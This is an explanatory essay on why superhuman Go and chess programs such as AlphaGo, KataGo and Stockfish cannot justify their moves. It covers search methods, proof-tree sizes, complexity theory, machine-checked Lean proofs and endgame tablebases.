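# Trusting superhuman Go and chess programs that cannot explain their moves

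## How a Go or chess program chooses a move, and what checking it could mean

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any human. The turning point in chess came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go it came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Such programs are *superhuman* in the sense that they beat the best human players in ordinary play, but they do not play perfectly.

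This superiority makes the program's moves hard to check. A strong player can usually refute a weaker player's bad move by showing what goes wrong. When a superhuman program plays a move that looks bad, the human studying it is the weaker player, and the program gives only the move and a few numbers, without an argument. People rely on those numbers anyway. Professionals and national teams train with KataGo, the most widely used open-source Go program, and television commentators use it too, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*.

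### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. At the end, each player scores points for the area they control, and White gets some extra points to make up for moving second. The player with more points wins.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, he captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it whatever he does, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes". The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, but he can play only one stone per turn.

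A ladder is a forced chase in which the attacker reduces a stone to one liberty, the defender extends to escape, and the attacker reduces the longer chain to one liberty again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until the defender runs out of room at the edge and loses the chain. If another of the defender's stones already stands in the path, the defender escapes and the attacker is left with a trail of weak stones. Because neither side has a real choice of moves, beginners soon learn to read a ladder to its end.

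Programs have had more trouble with ladders than people do. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned without human games, learned to read them only late in training, well after much subtler ideas. Gary Snethen pointed to this remark in DeepMind's paper when he wrote to a mathematicians' mailing list, in an exchange preserved in a reply by Brent (2018). Minigo, an open-source program based on that paper, still occasionally chased losing ladders. KataGo's designer gave the program a ready-made input that marks the stones a ladder can catch. A network may struggle with something people find easy, so brilliant play in difficult positions is weak evidence of reliability in simple ones.

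### Two networks and a search

A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn and a chess player about 35, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. No program can follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. AlphaGo and its successors narrow the search with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training.

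The *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a prior probability of being worth playing. The *value network* estimates the expected result from a position, for example 0.58 for a 58 percent chance that the player to move will win. In KataGo the two are branches of a single network. The policy network focuses the search on promising moves, and the value network shortens it by evaluating positions without playing the game out.

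The policy network in the 2016 version of AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games, then improved through *self-play*, or games against itself. The value network learned from another 30 million positions from self-play. KataGo trains without human games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe its training as a loop. The program plays itself, using a search to choose each move. Training then adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search favoured, and the value network towards the actual winner. Since the search normally plays better than the policy network alone, imitating it makes the policy network stronger, which makes the next round of search stronger.

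The value network therefore learns which side tends to win when the program plays itself. It is not trained on the result under perfect play, because nobody knows that result for most positions.

The search has the name *Monte Carlo tree search*, after older programs that played semi-random games to the end and counted the wins. In KataGo it works like this:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program walks down the tree of continuations it has already examined, at each position following the move with the highest score under the rule given below.
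2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and runs the network once, which yields a prior for every legal move and a value.
3. It carries the value back up the path and updates the average for each move along it, reversing the sign of success at the opponent's turns.
4. It returns to the top and starts again.

One such pass through a position is a *visit*. When the time or the allotted number of visits runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. More visits make the program much stronger. Wang and colleagues rate the strongest KataGo network of their time, without any search, as comparable to a top-100 European player in one place and as competitive with top professionals in another. They estimate that it was already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits a move, and that it far surpassed them with ten million.

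### How the search can overrule the first guess

At each position on its way down, the program computes a score for every legal move:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from 0 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). P is the move's prior from the policy network. n is the number of visits to this move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The programmer sets the constant c, which controls how much the search explores. Programmers call rules of this kind PUCT, and the details vary between programs.

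The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. It starts out large for moves with a high prior, shrinks with every visit to the move, and slowly grows while the visits go elsewhere. Take c = 1.5 and two candidate moves with 139 visits between them, so that √N is about 11.79:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Average value Q | 0.50 | 0.58 |
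| Visits n | 120 | 19 |
| Bonus | 1.5 × 0.60 × 11.79 / 121 ≈ 0.088 | 1.5 × 0.01 × 11.79 / 20 ≈ 0.009 |
| Score | 0.588 | 0.589 |

The next visit goes to B, the move to which the policy network gave a very low probability. If both averages stayed where they are, B would draw level with A after a little under 500 visits in total, and would have about 650 of the first 1,000. In practice the averages shift as further visits explore the replies more deeply, and B's 0.58 may turn out to be too high because the search has missed a strong reply. But the policy network only steers the search early on, and after enough visits the choice of move depends on the values.

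### What Stockfish does differently

Stockfish, the best-known open-source chess program, examines moves to a certain depth, then starts again one step deeper. At each level it assumes that both sides choose their best option, so a move's score is the score of the position at the end of the best line for both players, not an average.

To save work, a chess program such as Stockfish uses a method called alpha-beta. Suppose it has found that one move keeps the game level. It then considers another move and finds that the first reply it examines wins a knight for the opponent. It can reject that move without examining the other replies, because the opponent needs only one good reply. Alpha-beta alone returns the same score as a full search to the same depth. Stockfish also cuts short its examination of moves that look unpromising, which risks missing a good move but helps on average.

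Deep Blue, which looked at 200 million positions a second, judged each of them by a formula that its programmers had written out, and they could add explicit rules when they found a gap. Stockfish once worked in a similar way. It now scores positions with a neural network small enough to run millions of times a second, so the programmers can no longer point to the line that made the judgement. What the user sees is a depth, a score and a principal line of play. (Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess program, searches in the AlphaGo manner.)

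The two designs fail somewhat differently. One badly misjudged position at the end of the main line can decide Stockfish's choice. Averaging dilutes a single misjudgement among hundreds of other values, but it doesn't help when the network makes the same mistake throughout a branch.

### Move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played Black. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally against one of Lee's to press it towards the edge. Players had learned to make this move nearer the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much solid territory underneath. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal that the move surprised him. A caption at Google Arts & Culture describes it as contrary to all conventional teaching.

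Google announced that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. The figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and was probably the policy network's prior. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the writer Nina Haikara that this network learned to mimic the preferences of human experts. The figure therefore estimates how likely a human expert was to play the move, not how good the move was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* notes that AlphaGo had held a strong position but followed that move with a mistake at move 79, and Lee won the game.

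Under the formula with c = 1.5, an unvisited move with a prior as low as 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.05 only after about 110,000 visits to the other moves. This is only an illustration, since AlphaGo's real settings were different. AlphaGo played the move because its search and value network outweighed the very low prior from its policy network.

For such a choice, AlphaGo could list the lines it had explored, the number of visits to each, the replies it expected and the win rate it assigned along the way. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point. The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead at that point. A year later David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said in an account from Google that the team could always ask AlphaGo how well it thought it was doing.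 Here "confident" and "thought" both refer to a single number between 0 and 1.

AlphaGo could not give a reason for move 37. As Snethen noted in 2018, a program of this type can show its variations and values, but it cannot explain why it rated one position above another. Following the variations does not help much. Move 37 scored well because the positions after it scored well, and those scored well because the network's weights produced high numbers for them. No step in that chain is a statement such as "White's group on the right is now short of room". The full match commentaries that DeepMind published in September 2016 did contain reasons, but these came from three human professionals, Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The program contributed its assessments during play, according to Garlock (2016) in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*.

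Lee may have gone wrong later, so AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the move was a stroke of genius, although it encourages that view. Other programs have since been used to analyze the position. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) published an analysis by KataGo, which would have made one exchange first and then played the same move. But these programs' evaluations, like AlphaGo's, are sets of numbers.

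### True value, and three different questions

Whether move 37 was a mistake has a definite answer. The rules determine the result of every finished game. One move earlier, the position is won for the player to move if any of his options leads to a win for him, and lost if every option leads to a win for his opponent. Repeating this step backwards assigns a result to every position, including the opening one. That result, which follows if both sides play perfectly, is the position's *true value*. It is a win, a draw or a loss in chess, and a win or a loss in Go when White's compensation includes half a point, as it usually does. A *sound move* keeps the true value of the position.

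Several moves in a position may be sound. In a lost position every move is sound, because none can make the result worse. A sound move also doesn't have to gain the most points. AlphaGo picked the move that gave it the highest chance of winning and, as Scientific American explains, would take a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. A human expert who sees it give up points at the end of a game has not found an error if it can still force a win.

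A win rate of 0.58 is a forecast of how games between players like the program would turn out. It is not the position's true value, which can never be 0.58 in Go or chess. A forecast can be excellent on average and still be wrong about a particular position. Finding the true value would require working back from the ends of the game, and even a proof tree, the smallest set of lines that would establish that value, is usually far too large to compute.

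"Can this move be checked?" therefore runs together three questions.

One question is whether the program really produced the move. Spectators never see this directly. When KataGo played a public match in Seoul in July 2026, a professional named Lee Dan-bi placed its stones on the board, and the audience trusted that she was relaying the program's choices. Records, the saved network and a second run can provide evidence of a move's origin. But confirming that the program produced a move doesn't show that the move was good. AlphaGo's move 79, for example, was authentic but a mistake.

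Whether a move is sound depends only on the game. A move that keeps the true value does so whether it was chosen by a network, by a grandmaster or at random. Someone can therefore check the move without understanding the program, provided they have another way to find the true value.

Why the program chose this move rather than another is a question about the program alone. The search record answers it at one level by showing that the move received the most visits because its average value stayed high. A deeper answer would say which features of the position the network responded to. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point of the board, but Wang and colleagues note that these predictions are there to speed up training and take no part in choosing the move. A map of them therefore doesn't explain the move, though a Go player could easily read it as an argument for it.

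Brent, replying to Snethen, doubted that people explain their decisions much better. He wrote that the reasoning a doctor or financial planner offers is often made up afterwards, with gaps and with intuition at the crucial points, and that we trust such people partly because society can punish them for mistakes. If he is right, programs that give no reasons differ less from human experts than it first seems. But a stated reason is still useful because, unlike a win rate, it gives the listener something specific to challenge. If a professional says that a move works because a ladder favours Black, anyone can read out the ladder to check.

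Any combination of answers is possible. A program can play a sound move because of a misjudgement that happens not to matter, and understanding a program well doesn't guarantee that its moves are sound. Bill Gosper, in the same exchange, suspected that AlphaGo's knowledge amounted to "millions of special cases", and that it "conceivably retains a bug or two". Five years later, Wang and colleagues found a large bug in KataGo, involving ring-shaped groups, by training an opposing program to look for weaknesses.

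### How strong the programs are now

The best recent measurement against a human comes from that match in Seoul, where Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo between 17 and 21 July 2026. Shin played Black with a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before White's first move. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리* put this head start at 18.5 points. Shin had five hours a game plus one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds, on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and had to stop computing while Shin thought, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

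Even under those limits, the program reportedly examined 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If that figure counts visits, it is about six times the number at which Wang and colleagues judged an older KataGo network to be much stronger than any human.

KataGo won the first game. The coach of the Korean national team, commenting on television, said he had never seen its second move before. Shin kept his lead into the middle of the game, made a mistake at move 90, and then tried and failed to capture a large group in the centre. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패* reports that he resigned after 245 moves. In the second game Shin steered into a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate it, and later cut a large white group in two. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported. He won the third game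 by 11.5 points in 221 moves, and The Korea Times reported that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent.

Before the match, many experts had said that a single win would count as a success, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need a six-stone handicap. When Shin began preparing against a program of similar strength, he could not win one practice game at two stones. After the match he would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently at that handicap. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수*, that on even terms he could hardly hope to win by protecting a lead and would have to go back to fighting. Before the series he had put his chances in a fighting game below 10 percent. Three games are a small sample, but the gap between the best human and KataGo, under these conditions and after months of study, was probably somewhere near two stones.

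So a superhuman program can lose a match to a human who starts far enough ahead. The loss does not by itself show that KataGo made an unsound move. With two extra black stones on the board, White's position was almost certainly lost from the start, and no move can worsen the true value of a lost position. The clearest errors in the series were Shin's. He lost one game even though every game began with the estimate at about 99 percent in his favour. This could happen because the estimate forecasts how a player of KataGo's quality would do with such a lead, not how Shin would.

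KataGo does not play perfectly. In Seoul it ran at a particular setting, on particular hardware, for 20 seconds a move. Programs of its type generally play better with more visits, and a perfect player would not improve with extra time. KataGo's games against itself also show that it is imperfect. When it plays itself from the empty board under fixed rules, Black wins some games and White wins others. Perfect play from the empty board would always give the same result, so in some of those games the losing side had a winning position and made a mistake that lost it.

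## Why a strong move has no short proof

Some of KataGo's games against itself must contain a move that threw away a won position, but nobody can say which move it was. Identifying it would require proofs of the position's true value just before and just after the move. For an ordinary middlegame position, such proofs are far too large to write down.

### A proof for a game with seven counters

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player claims he can win by taking one.

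A sample game can't prove this, because the opponent may have played badly in it. The player has to show an answer to everything the opponent could do. But he needs only one good move at each of his own turns and can ignore his other options. His proof goes like this:

1. He takes one counter, leaving six.
2. If the opponent takes one, he takes two. If the opponent takes two, he takes one. Three counters remain either way.
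3. If the opponent now takes one, he takes the last two. If the opponent takes two, he takes the last one.

The opponent has two choices at each of two turns, which makes four lines of play, and the player wins all four. Those lines form a proof tree. A game starting from seven counters could go 21 different ways, but the other 17 don't affect the claim.

Lecture slides from Duke University frame the general question as whether the first player has a move such that, for every reply by the second, the first has another move, and so on to the end of the game. One filled grid is enough to prove that a sudoku puzzle has a solution, but a proof about a game must cover every possible reply, so the number of cases multiplies each time the second player moves.

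Suppose a game lasts d turns, with b possible moves at each. The full game tree has about b^d lines. A proof tree needs only one move at each of the prover's turns, but it must include all b moves at each of the opponent's. Since the opponent has half the turns, the proof tree has about b^(d/2) lines.

### The size of a proof for chess or Go

Chess is usually estimated at roughly 35 possible moves a turn and 80 turns a game, counting both players' turns. A proof tree then has 35^40 lines, or about 10^62. For Go, with 250 possible moves a turn and 150 turns, a proof tree has 250^75 lines, or about 10^180. The full trees are roughly the squares of these numbers. The computer scientist Albert Zobrist put the full chess tree at about 10^125 in an encyclopedia entry quoted in University at Buffalo's *CSE 472/572, Spring 2002* (2002). A computer checking a billion lines a second since the Big Bang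 would have checked fewer than 10^27.

These figures are based on averages from games between sensible players, but a proof must also cover bad replies. Some of these lose quickly and shorten the tree, while others prolong a hopeless position. The exponents are therefore rough, but no plausible correction would make a proof feasible.

Merging lines that reach the same position shortens the proof more. In the counter game, both of the opponent's first replies lead to three counters, so the proof covers that position only once. With merging, a proof never needs more entries than there are positions. For chess, the Chessprogramming wiki gives Shirish Chinchalkar's 1996 upper bound of 10^46.25 reachable positions. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, so the limit for Go is about 10^170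 entries.

A real proof could have far fewer entries than the maximum, because it needs only one move for the prover in each position and so leaves out most positions. But even a trillionth of the maximum for chess would be about 10^34 entries.

Merging also requires that the position alone determines what can happen next. Many Go rulesets break this condition with a "superko" rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The legal moves then depend on the history of the game, so two lines that reach the same arrangement of stones may have to stay separate. Chess has a milder version, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

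### What a proof about a move must contain

A winning move can be proved sound with one proof tree showing that the player wins against every reply, since no result is better than a win.

Proving that a move is best in a drawn chess position takes two trees. The first shows that the player can avoid losing after the move. The second shows that the player didn't miss a win. It starts before the move, lists every option the player had, and gives the opponent a reply to each that avoids defeat. Most positions between strong chess players are level or nearly level, so proving that a move is good usually takes both trees.

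Draws are usually impossible in Go, so one tree is enough to prove a move sound, by showing either that the move wins by force or that the position was already lost. Proving that a move was a mistake takes two trees, one showing that another move would have won and one showing that the move played loses. Nobody has any of these trees for AlphaGo's move 37.

### A large tree can have a short proof

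A game can have an enormous number of lines and still be easy. In one such game, two players take turns removing one or two counters, and whoever takes the last one wins. With seven million counters, the number of lines in the proof tree showing that the first player can win has more than 700,000 digits. Yet the same claim has a two-sentence proof. The first player takes one counter, then takes two whenever the opponent takes one and one whenever the opponent takes two. The number left after each of the first player's turns is always a multiple of three, and eventually it is zero.

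In 2006 Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, compared chess with nim, a game of taking counters from several heaps. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, yet their winning strategy is very easy. He asked whether chess might also have an easy strategy that people have failed to find.

Go has a short proof that Black can always get at least a draw from the empty board if White gets no compensation for moving second. If he couldn't, White would have a winning strategy. Black could then pass on his first turn, which the rules allow, and use that strategy himself. The players can't both win, so White has no such strategy. The proof doesn't use a game tree, but it also doesn't give a good move for Black, and it fails once White receives compensation.

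So the size of the game tree doesn't show that strong moves in chess and Go have no short proofs. Fraenkel considered results from complexity theory better evidence.

### What the complexity theorems establish

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Standard chess has only one size, so theorists study chess on an n-by-n board with more pieces but still one king per side. They ask whether White can force a win from a given position. An algorithm is considered fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, and slow if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. Similarly, a proof is short if its length grows like a fixed power of n.

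Four classes of problems matter here, and each includes the ones before it:

- P contains the problems with a fast algorithm.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short written proof that a fast algorithm can check. Sudoku on larger and larger grids is an example.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

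Theorists proved in the 1960s that P is smaller than EXPTIME. They believe all four classes differ, but nobody has proved that NP differs from PSPACE or EXPTIME. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast procedure can translate every problem in the class into it. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. They built huge positions in which locked pieces form corridors and the few pieces that can still move simulate a logical game already known to be this hard. James Storer proved that chess is PSPACE-complete when the number of moves has a limit that grows like a fixed power of the board size. According to *Generalized Chess is PSPACE-Complete*, an online explanation of his paper, he started from Generalized Geography, a game in which two players take turns extending a path through a network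 of arrows and a player who has nowhere new to go loses. Chess with a fifty-move rule scaled to the board belongs with Storer's version, because the pawn moves and captures eventually run out.

Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go is PSPACE-hard. J. M. Robson showed in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which only stops a player from immediately undoing a capture of a single stone. Wolfe notes in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that this result holds for Japanese rules. Robson's argument does not work under superko, and the exact complexity of Go under that rule is unknown. Some sources claim that Go is PSPACE-complete. Bob Hearn traced this claim to a textbook by Christos Papadimitriou, who had modified the rules to prevent extremely long games.

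| Generalised game | Result | No fast algorithm | No short proofs for all won positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess without a move limit | EXPTIME-complete | proved | true if NP differs from EXPTIME |
| Chess with limited length | PSPACE-complete | true if P differs from PSPACE | true if NP differs from PSPACE |
| Go, basic ko rule | EXPTIME-complete | proved | true if NP differs from EXPTIME |
| Go, superko rule | PSPACE-hard | true if P differs from PSPACE | true if NP differs from PSPACE |

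The last column is weaker than people often assume. If every won position in unlimited chess had a short proof, chess would belong to NP, and so would every other problem in EXPTIME. Hardly any theorist expects that, but nobody has ruled it out. (The column concerns written proofs. Interactive proofs, in which the checker asks questions, can cover more.)

Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether every won position has a short proof, because NP could still equal EXPTIME. If P equalled NP, however, NP would be smaller than EXPTIME, and some won positions in unlimited chess would have no short proof.

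Widely held beliefs about complexity sometimes turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain logic problems must be. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the outside group assigned to verify the proof includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. In November OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P and NP question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that this doesn't imply P differs from NP. Neither result decides whether NP equals EXPTIME.

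### One fixed board

None of these theorems applies directly to the 8-by-8 chessboard or the 19-by-19 Go board. Hans Bodlaender (1997) explained why in a newsgroup discussion, noting that ordinary chess can be solved in constant time. The constant is absurdly large, but complexity theory only concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the board, and here the size is fixed. In principle, a finite table could hold the right move for every position.

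The theorems also concern the hardest positions on large boards, which look nothing like positions from real games. Manurung, in *Computational Intractability of Fischer Random Chess*, argues that shuffling the back-rank pieces at the start leaves the result for generalised chess unchanged, because that result concerns arbitrary positions and not games from a fixed start. For the same reason, the theorem does not establish how hard the normal starting position is. Lichtenstein and Sipser likewise warned against applying their result to the empty Go board.

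A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* took the hardness of generalised chess as prima facie evidence that real chess will always have a large core of tactics that resists simple analysis. That is a reasonable guess, and long experience with chess and Go supports it, since nobody has found a rule like "leave a multiple of three" for either game. But a short proof that move 37 wins could still exist without contradicting any known theorem.

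### Moves that do have short proofs

Some moves are easy to prove. They leave the opponent few replies that matter, or they end the game soon.

In a forced checkmate in three moves, if White's first two moves give check, Black may have only two legal replies each time, and the whole proof has four lines. If those moves don't give check and Black has 35 replies each time, the proof has 1,225 lines, which a computer can check easily but a person would find tedious. With 35 replies to each move, a mate in ten needs nearly 10^14 lines. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) states the general rule that, for any fixed number of moves, a fast algorithm can decide whether a forced mate exists. The exponential growth comes from letting the number of moves increase.

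A Go ladder can last for dozens of turns and still have a short proof. The defender has perhaps 250 legal moves at each turn, but unless the defender extends the chased chain or captures one of the chasing stones, the attacker takes the chain. The proof can therefore cover all the other replies in one sentence, which leaves close to a single line of play to check. It shows only that the defender can't save those stones. The defender may abandon them and play twice elsewhere, and whether that exchange is good depends on the whole board. On large boards, composed ladders can give the players real choices, and Wolfe cites a proof by Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp that solving such ladders is PSPACE-complete.

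The end of a Go game is sometimes manageable too, because safe stones may have divided the board into separate regions by then. Müller and Gasser explain how to analyze each region alone and combine the results without searching the full board, provided that no ko fights remain. Wolfe proved that endgames of this kind are PSPACE-hard, so even this method has limits as they grow.

Refuting a blunder is usually short as well. If a player leaves his queen where a pawn can take it, his opponent only has to point to the pawn. This proves that the player loses his queen, but that he will also lose the game is a judgement, unless so few pieces remain that a tablebase gives the position's true value. People accept the refutation because that judgement is extremely reliable in ordinary positions. Showing that a move is bad is therefore much easier than showing that it is good, which requires checking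 every reply instead of finding one strong one.

Move 37 belonged to none of these groups. It captured nothing and didn't force Lee to answer in a particular place, and more than 300 points on the board were empty. Lee resigned after move 211, so another 174 moves followed, 87 of them his. If only two replies had been worth considering on each of his turns, a tree covering them would have had 2^87 lines, or about 10^26. With ten replies, it would have had 10^87. Neither tree would be a proof, because someone would have had to decide which replies were worth considering.

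### Why the search record is not a proof

A proof tree includes every reply by the opponent, and each of its lines ends in a settled result. A program's search record also consists of moves and replies, but Monte Carlo tree search barely examines most replies, and its lines usually stop at an estimate from the value network. KataGo reportedly examined 26,000 variations for each move in Seoul, which was enough for very strong play but only a negligible fraction of a proof.

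The win rate has the same limitation. A single successful defence refutes the claim that a move wins by force, but one loss doesn't refute a win rate of 58 percent. A proof that the position is lost wouldn't refute it either, because players as strong as the program might still win 58 percent of games from there.

A mate in three reported by a chess program such as Stockfish is a claim about perfect play. A shortcut in the program's search could in principle have skipped a defence, but anyone can check the few possible lines without the shortcut. There is no comparable claim to check when the program gives a quiet move a score slightly better than level.

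### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, an answer can come with a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or programs can write out a mathematical proof in full detail. A small checking program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Software verifies the solutions submitted to the leaderboard run by Lean.

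On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest had only prose proofs, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors.

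A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that one had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worried about the more than half that had no Lean check.

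Experts can examine a prose proof line by line and find errors such as a wrong sign. With a Lean proof, they can have good reason to believe the result without understanding the argument. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was "pretty sure" that the proof was real because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that result for many years, found the text unclear and in places senseless. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November an Anthropic model produced a claimed proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel can process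 a proof of that length, though no person could read it all carefully.

The Lean check covers only the formal statement it is given. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a reader still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematicians intended and that the proof doesn't add extra assumptions. For example, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. The checker could also have a bug. Root.cz reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's VP and VNP proof.

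The rules of Go fit on a page, so a Lean user could easily write "Black can force a win after this move" as a precise theorem. Lean would accept a valid proof whether it came from KataGo or a person. But KataGo doesn't produce one, and the only known general method of proving the theorem is to build the game tree.

OpenAI could also choose which results to publish. It says its model failed on thousands of the problems it received, and nobody has to rely on an answer to those. A Go program has to choose a move at every turn, including in positions where nobody can prove that a move is good.

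## Positions where the right move is known for certain

Researchers have solved a few whole games and a small part of chess. If a chess position has seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, anyone can look up whether it is a win, draw or loss with perfect play, and which moves preserve that result. Researchers can use these positions to count the mistakes that strong programs make.

### Working backwards from checkmate

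The chess tables come from retrograde analysis, a method that starts with finished games and works back. Take the ending in which White has a king and queen and Black has only a king. If mirror images count as one, the three pieces have fewer than 40,000 possible arrangements. A computer lists them all, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks White's wins in rounds. (In chess notation the letter gives the column and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.)

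1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. In one of them White's king is on c6, White's queen is on b7 and Black's king is on b8.
2. It marks every position in which White, to move, can reach a position from step 1. If the queen is still on h7, White can play it to b7 and win at once. If Black's king is on d8 instead, the queen gives mate on d7.
3. It marks every position in which Black, to move, has at least one legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position. With White's king on c6, the queen on h7 and Black's king on c8, Black can only go to b8 or d8, and both lose.
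4. It marks every position in which White can reach a position from step 3. If White's king is one square further back, on c5, it can step to c6, so White can force mate in two.

The computer repeats steps 3 and 4 until a round marks no new positions. In this ending White never needs more than ten moves. The unmarked positions are draws, for example because Black can take the queen.

The words "at least one legal move" in step 3 keep the table from counting stalemates as wins for White. A player who has no legal move but isn't in check is stalemated, and the game is a draw. Without those words, "every legal move loses" would be true for him because he has no moves.

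The computer calculates the value of each position only once, so the work grows with the number of positions rather than the much larger number of possible move sequences.

### How large the tables are

When both sides have pieces that can win, the computer also works backwards from Black's wins. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the computer needs the tables for those endings first. It also needs the tables for endings in which a pawn has reached the far side and become a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

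There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal chess positions with seven pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for them in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many.

In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess put some of the eight-piece positions online. Lichess' *Op1* explains that these tables, built by Marc Bourzutschky, cover positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, which greatly reduces the number of other endings the computer has to solve first. For one ordinary rook ending with four pawns, a full calculation would involve 175 eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that to eight but make some of the values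 wrong.

The new eight-piece tables fill 63 tebibytes. They hold only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but cover about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Lichess does not expect complete eight-piece tables soon, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces.

### How people check the tables

Each entry in a table must be consistent with the entries for the positions one move later. If the table gives White a mate in 12, one of White's moves must lead to a position where Black can hold out for exactly 11 more moves, and no move may lead to a quicker mate. If it gives a draw, the player to move must have a move that keeps the draw and none that wins.

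If every entry passes these tests, the whole table is right, because each win leads step by step to checkmate. Without the distances to mate, a table that listed only "win" or "draw" could contain positions that lead round in a circle and never reach mate, each labelled a win because the next one is.

Such a test still relies on a program that generates the legal moves. If that program has the same error in its rules as the one that built the table, the test won't find it. Comparing the table with one built by another author gives some protection. Eugene Nalimov ran a self-consistency test on each of his tables. His tables and Wirth's also contained the same number of mutual zugzwangs in all endings with up to five pieces. (A mutual zugzwang is a position in which either player would do better if it were the opponent's turn.) Matching totals are good evidence, though weaker than a comparison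 of every entry.

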